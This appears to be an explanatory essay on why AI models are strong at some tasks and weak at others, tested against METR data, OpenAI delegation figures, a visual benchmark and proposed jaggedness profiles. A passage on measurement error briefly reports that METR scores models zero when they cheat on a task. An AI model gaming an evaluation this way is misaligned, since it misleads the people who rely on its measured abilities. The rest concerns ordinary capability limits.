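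Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, has a narrower explanation. He thinks AI agents do best at software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. METR has suggested that agents did well on MirrorCode, a newer set of programming tasks, because the tasks have precise specifications, because companies already train on similar ones, or both.

*Cognitive Dark Matter* (Mineault, Griffiths and Escola, 2026) suggests that models perform unevenly because written text records what people concluded but little of how they got there. It therefore expects models to be weak in abilities that leave few traces in text, such as noticing one's own mistakes, changing a failing strategy, finding a new explanation and understanding other people's feelings. The paper proposes training models on records of these processes, including eye movements, people thinking aloud and brain activity.

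For the hospital, the explanations would lead to different forecasts:

| Explanation | Where a model should be strong | Where it should be weak |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap checking | Calculating a dose | Deciding whether to stop treatment |
| Closeness to training tasks | Answering exam questions | Following one hospital's own procedures |
| Little need for new ideas | Applying a published guideline | Explaining symptoms nobody has described before |
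| Abilities that leave few traces | Summarising a patient's record | Noticing that its own diagnosis no longer fits |

A forecaster can judge from a task's description whether it is easy to check or needs new ideas. It is harder to judge how similar the task is to training tasks, because companies rarely disclose what they train on. In Gans's basic model, no property of a task would predict weak spots.

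Mineault and colleagues illustrate their explanation with chess. They asked three leading models from late 2025 to build a web application with three puzzles in which the player can checkmate in one move. In ten attempts per model, none could do it reliably. The models usually wrote working code for the board but set up invalid positions. An ordinary chess library can verify a position, but the models failed to use one, which is some evidence against the idea that models do well wherever checking is easy.

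Mineault and colleagues' statistical evidence is weaker. For each model, they compared the length of task it completes 80% of the time with the length it completes 50% of the time. If the risk of failure were constant throughout a task, the first length would be about 0.32 times the second. The ratio has been about 0.2 for models since GPT-4, and it is 0.04 for people. Mineault and colleagues think people do better on long tasks because they notice and correct their mistakes. But Zhao's proof shows that a mixture of easy and hard tasks could produce the same ratios, so the ratios are poor evidence about self-correction.

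They also examined the 37 benchmarks that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI reported when they released three models in late 2025. They had GPT-5.2 sort the benchmarks into three tiers by how far AI has mastered the abilities each one tests. Almost all were in the middle tier, and only two clearly tested abilities in the least-mastered tier. If the sorting is right, methods that infer missing scores from published ones have little information about these abilities.

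### A direct test on METR's tasks

In 2026, a researcher tested most of these explanations on METR's data. METR's time-horizon curves predict how often a model will succeed at a task from how long the task takes a human expert. The researcher measured how far the real success rate departed from that prediction:

departure = predicted success rate − actual success rate.

If a model is predicted to succeed at a task 60% of the time but succeeds 85% of the time, the departure is −25 percentage points, and the task is easier for AI than its length suggests. The researcher averaged the departures of four models (Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3-Codex) and looked for task properties that predicted the average.

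GPT-5.4 rated the tasks on about 25 factors, nearly all of them yes-or-no questions. It worked inside each task's environment, with the same files and tools as an agent attempting the task. Some factors were about checking, such as whether the agent can find out its exact score as often as it likes. Others were about whether the task resembles those used in training, needs new ideas, or splits into short parts. Composite factors combined several of these. One, based on Greenblatt's idea, was "yes" only for pure software tasks where the agent can estimate its score with little effort and needs no new ideas.

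The researcher tried the method on a small subset of tasks and named the three most promising factors before running the full analysis. One was Greenblatt's combination without the restriction to software. Another was whether the task either lets the agent steadily improve its score by combining known approaches or is so straightforward that the agent doesn't need to.

None of the three was clearly related to the departures. The effects were small, one pointed in the wrong direction, and the margins of error were wide. Only one of the other factors, whether known approaches are enough to solve the task, was significant in the expected direction, and it was barely significant on one of three statistical measures. Few factors reached significance even without a correction for the false positives that come from testing many factors at once.

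The researcher still thinks that models are uneven within these tasks, and attributes the result mainly to problems with the data and method. The tasks cover a narrow range, mostly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can grade all of them. Performance might differ much more between these tasks and, say, writing or medical judgement.

The narrow range matters especially for the checking explanation. Karpathy's claim is about whether a program can score attempts during training, but the factors measured whether an agent can check its own work during the task. METR can grade every task automatically, so its data contain no comparison tasks that fail Karpathy's condition.

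Errors in the human times can also make a task look unusually hard for AI, as when a task listed as taking one hour really takes most experts three. METR uses the average time of the people who succeeded. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), taking failed human attempts into account raised models' time horizons by 28% to 47%. Even accurate times may be a poor measure of difficulty for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for AI hardly changes between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes, then rises with length. A standard curve assumes a steady rise, so some departures from it may come from its shape.

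The ratings could also be wrong. The researcher spot-checked only some of them, and a yes-or-no answer is a crude measure of something like novelty. GPT-5.4 did not see reference solutions, even though such solutions had made Ge and colleagues' difficulty forecasts more accurate. The success rates also contain errors, because METR scores a model zero if it cheats, even on a task it could have solved honestly.

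After reading many records of agents' work, the researcher's best guess was that models do well on tasks close to their training and on tasks where they can improve step by step. But the null result made the researcher more doubtful that simple, measurable properties can describe models' uneven performance. The result does not rule out an effect, since the margins of error were wide enough that the study could have missed a moderate one.

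### Differences in research work

OpenAI's staff give many of their tasks to coding agents, and OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the agents finish without human help. From August to mid-October, the estimate was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

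Someone relying on the checking explanation would probably have ranked these two tasks in the wrong order, because a program can test whether such code gives the right output and how fast it runs, whereas it may take days to learn whether an agent has missed a problem in a training run. A prediction based on closeness to training would probably have failed too, since developers train models heavily on writing code.

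Task length could explain the order only if the coding jobs were far longer. In October, agents completed 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight. Doubling the length therefore lowered the success rate by 11 percentage points, while the gap between the two kinds of work was 54 points.

But researchers choose which tasks to give the agents. They may delegate routine monitoring and keep the difficult cases, but delegate coding jobs of every kind. OpenAI warns that changes in what researchers delegate may have affected the rise in success since March. The hospital would have the same problem if it compared specialties whose doctors used the model for different tasks.

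METR's newer tests fit the checking explanation better. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models are rapidly improving at skills relevant to AI research. According to Newsroom America, the models were weaker at tasks that require judgement than at coding. METR asked the models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the results useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

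An evaluation design is hard to check and requires new ideas, so failure at designing one supports both explanations equally. Scoring someone else's argument is also hard to check but requires few new ideas. Failure at scoring therefore favours difficulty of checking over the need for new ideas as the explanation, though one task is very little evidence.

Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what models can do at work. He compared the length of task that models complete 80% of the time in OpenAI's and Google's internal data with the length implied by benchmark scores. The benchmark figure was 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times for Google. The checking explanation predicts a gap in this direction, because benchmark tasks have clear instructions and automatic grading, while office work often has neither. The size of the gap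 is less reliable, because Naam compared an extrapolation with estimated times for tasks that staff had chosen to delegate.

### Visual tasks that people find easy

Some of the largest gaps between people and models are in vision. ActiveVision, a benchmark introduced by Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *An Exam for Active Observers*, has 17 kinds of task, with five images of each. One asks for the number of separate patches of grassland in an aerial photograph. Another asks the viewer to follow a tangled rope and list the labels along it. Three people averaged 96.1%, at about half a minute per image. The models did far worse, even when they could write and run their own image-processing code:

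| Model | Without tools | With code |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 10.6% | 37.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 3.5% | 50.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.4% | 24.7% |

Raising GPT-5.5's reasoning from none to the maximum increased the cost per image almost a hundredfold, but accuracy rose only from 2.4% to 10.6%.

Neither the ease of checking answers nor the novelty of the tasks would have predicted these failures. A program generated the shapes in each image, so the exact answer is known, and developers could create unlimited training examples and score the answers automatically. The tasks also need no new ideas. A lack of training on such images could explain the failures, but an outsider would have had to know about it beforehand to predict them.

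Mineault and colleagues would have done little better at predicting these results. They place visual perception in the tier of abilities that AI has mastered, and visual attention in the middle tier. Their general argument fits the results better than their tiers do, because a caption describes what is in a picture but not where its writer looked. They propose training models on eye movements to address that kind of gap.

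Task length does not explain the failures either. On three tasks that required listing what lies along a path, no model listed a whole path correctly in any run. Models usually went wrong within the first one or two steps, so shorter paths would probably have helped little.

Zhang and colleagues designed every task in their benchmark so that a short description of the image could not contain the information needed for the answer. They predicted that a model would fail if it described the image to itself once and then reasoned from that description. The results agree with this prediction, but the benchmark has no matching tasks for which a short description would be enough, so the failures could have another cause, such as trouble seeing fine detail.

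When asked which parts of two images differed, GPT-5.5 missed every real difference at its three highest reasoning settings and never reported a false one. Such a failure would be easy to miss in a hospital, because a model that always reported "no change" would look accurate on a set of follow-up scans in which few areas had changed.

*HumanSightBench* (2026) also found consistent weaknesses on visual tasks that are easy for people, using 2,876 questions in seven areas such as reading text and tracking objects. It argues that researchers should establish, independently of model results, whether people can solve a question. This matters for forecasting because a test built from known failures cannot show how common failures are. Error counts can also mislead. If 70% of the questions on a test involve images and the rest only text, about 70% of a model's errors will involve images even if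 images are no harder for it than text.

The hospital has some reason to test specialties that depend on reading images, such as radiology, before those that depend mainly on written records. That reason comes from tests of models, not from any of the four explanations. It may not hold for the newest models, since ActiveVision's results cover models released by the summer of 2026.

### Publishing a profile for each model

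If nobody can reliably predict a model's weak areas, developers could at least publish the ones they find. In January 2026, Morris and colleagues proposed that they do this with jaggedness profiles, which compare a model with people on a range of tasks. For each task, the comparison is

z = (model's score − average human score) / standard deviation of human scores.

A z of 1 means that the model is one standard deviation better than the average person. Morris and colleagues suggest capping z at, for example, 3 in either direction, so that a few superhuman scores don't dominate the profile. The standard deviation of a model's z values is its jaggedness index, which is zero if the model is equally far above or below people on every task. They give an example with two tasks:

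| Model | Mathematics (AIME 2025) | Visual puzzles (ARC-AGI-1) | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.99 | −1.02 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.29 | 0.47 | 0.91 |

Gemini 3 Pro is less jagged than Gemini 2.5 Pro because it improved most where Gemini 2.5 Pro was weak. It scored 75% on the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, compared with 41% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 64.2% for the average person. Mineault and colleagues cite the ARC-AGI series as evidence that models struggle to adapt to unfamiliar rules. This result counts somewhat against that claim, although ARC-AGI-1 is the oldest test in the series. Profiles can also go out of date quickly, since a forecast for Gemini 3 Pro based on its predecessor's profile would have listed visual puzzles as a weakness.

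The profile's usefulness depends on how finely it divides tasks. Morris and colleagues consider dividing them by mental abilities, by practical skills or by how people use models. A list of 10 to 20 mental abilities would be easy to read but would not include nephrology. A list of practical skills could, but one European catalogue of occupational skills has about 14,000 entries, far too many for developers to test. Morris and colleagues also suggest comparing a model's measured profile with the one its users experience, which could show where people's expectations are wrong.

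Comparing a model with people can also rank specialties in the wrong order for the hospital. Suppose a model gets 60% of nephrology questions right, the same as the average doctor, and 80% of cardiology questions, where doctors average 90% with a standard deviation of 10 points. Its z-score would be 0 in nephrology and −1 in cardiology, so the profile would show cardiology as the weak spot, even though the model's error rate would be twice as high in nephrology.
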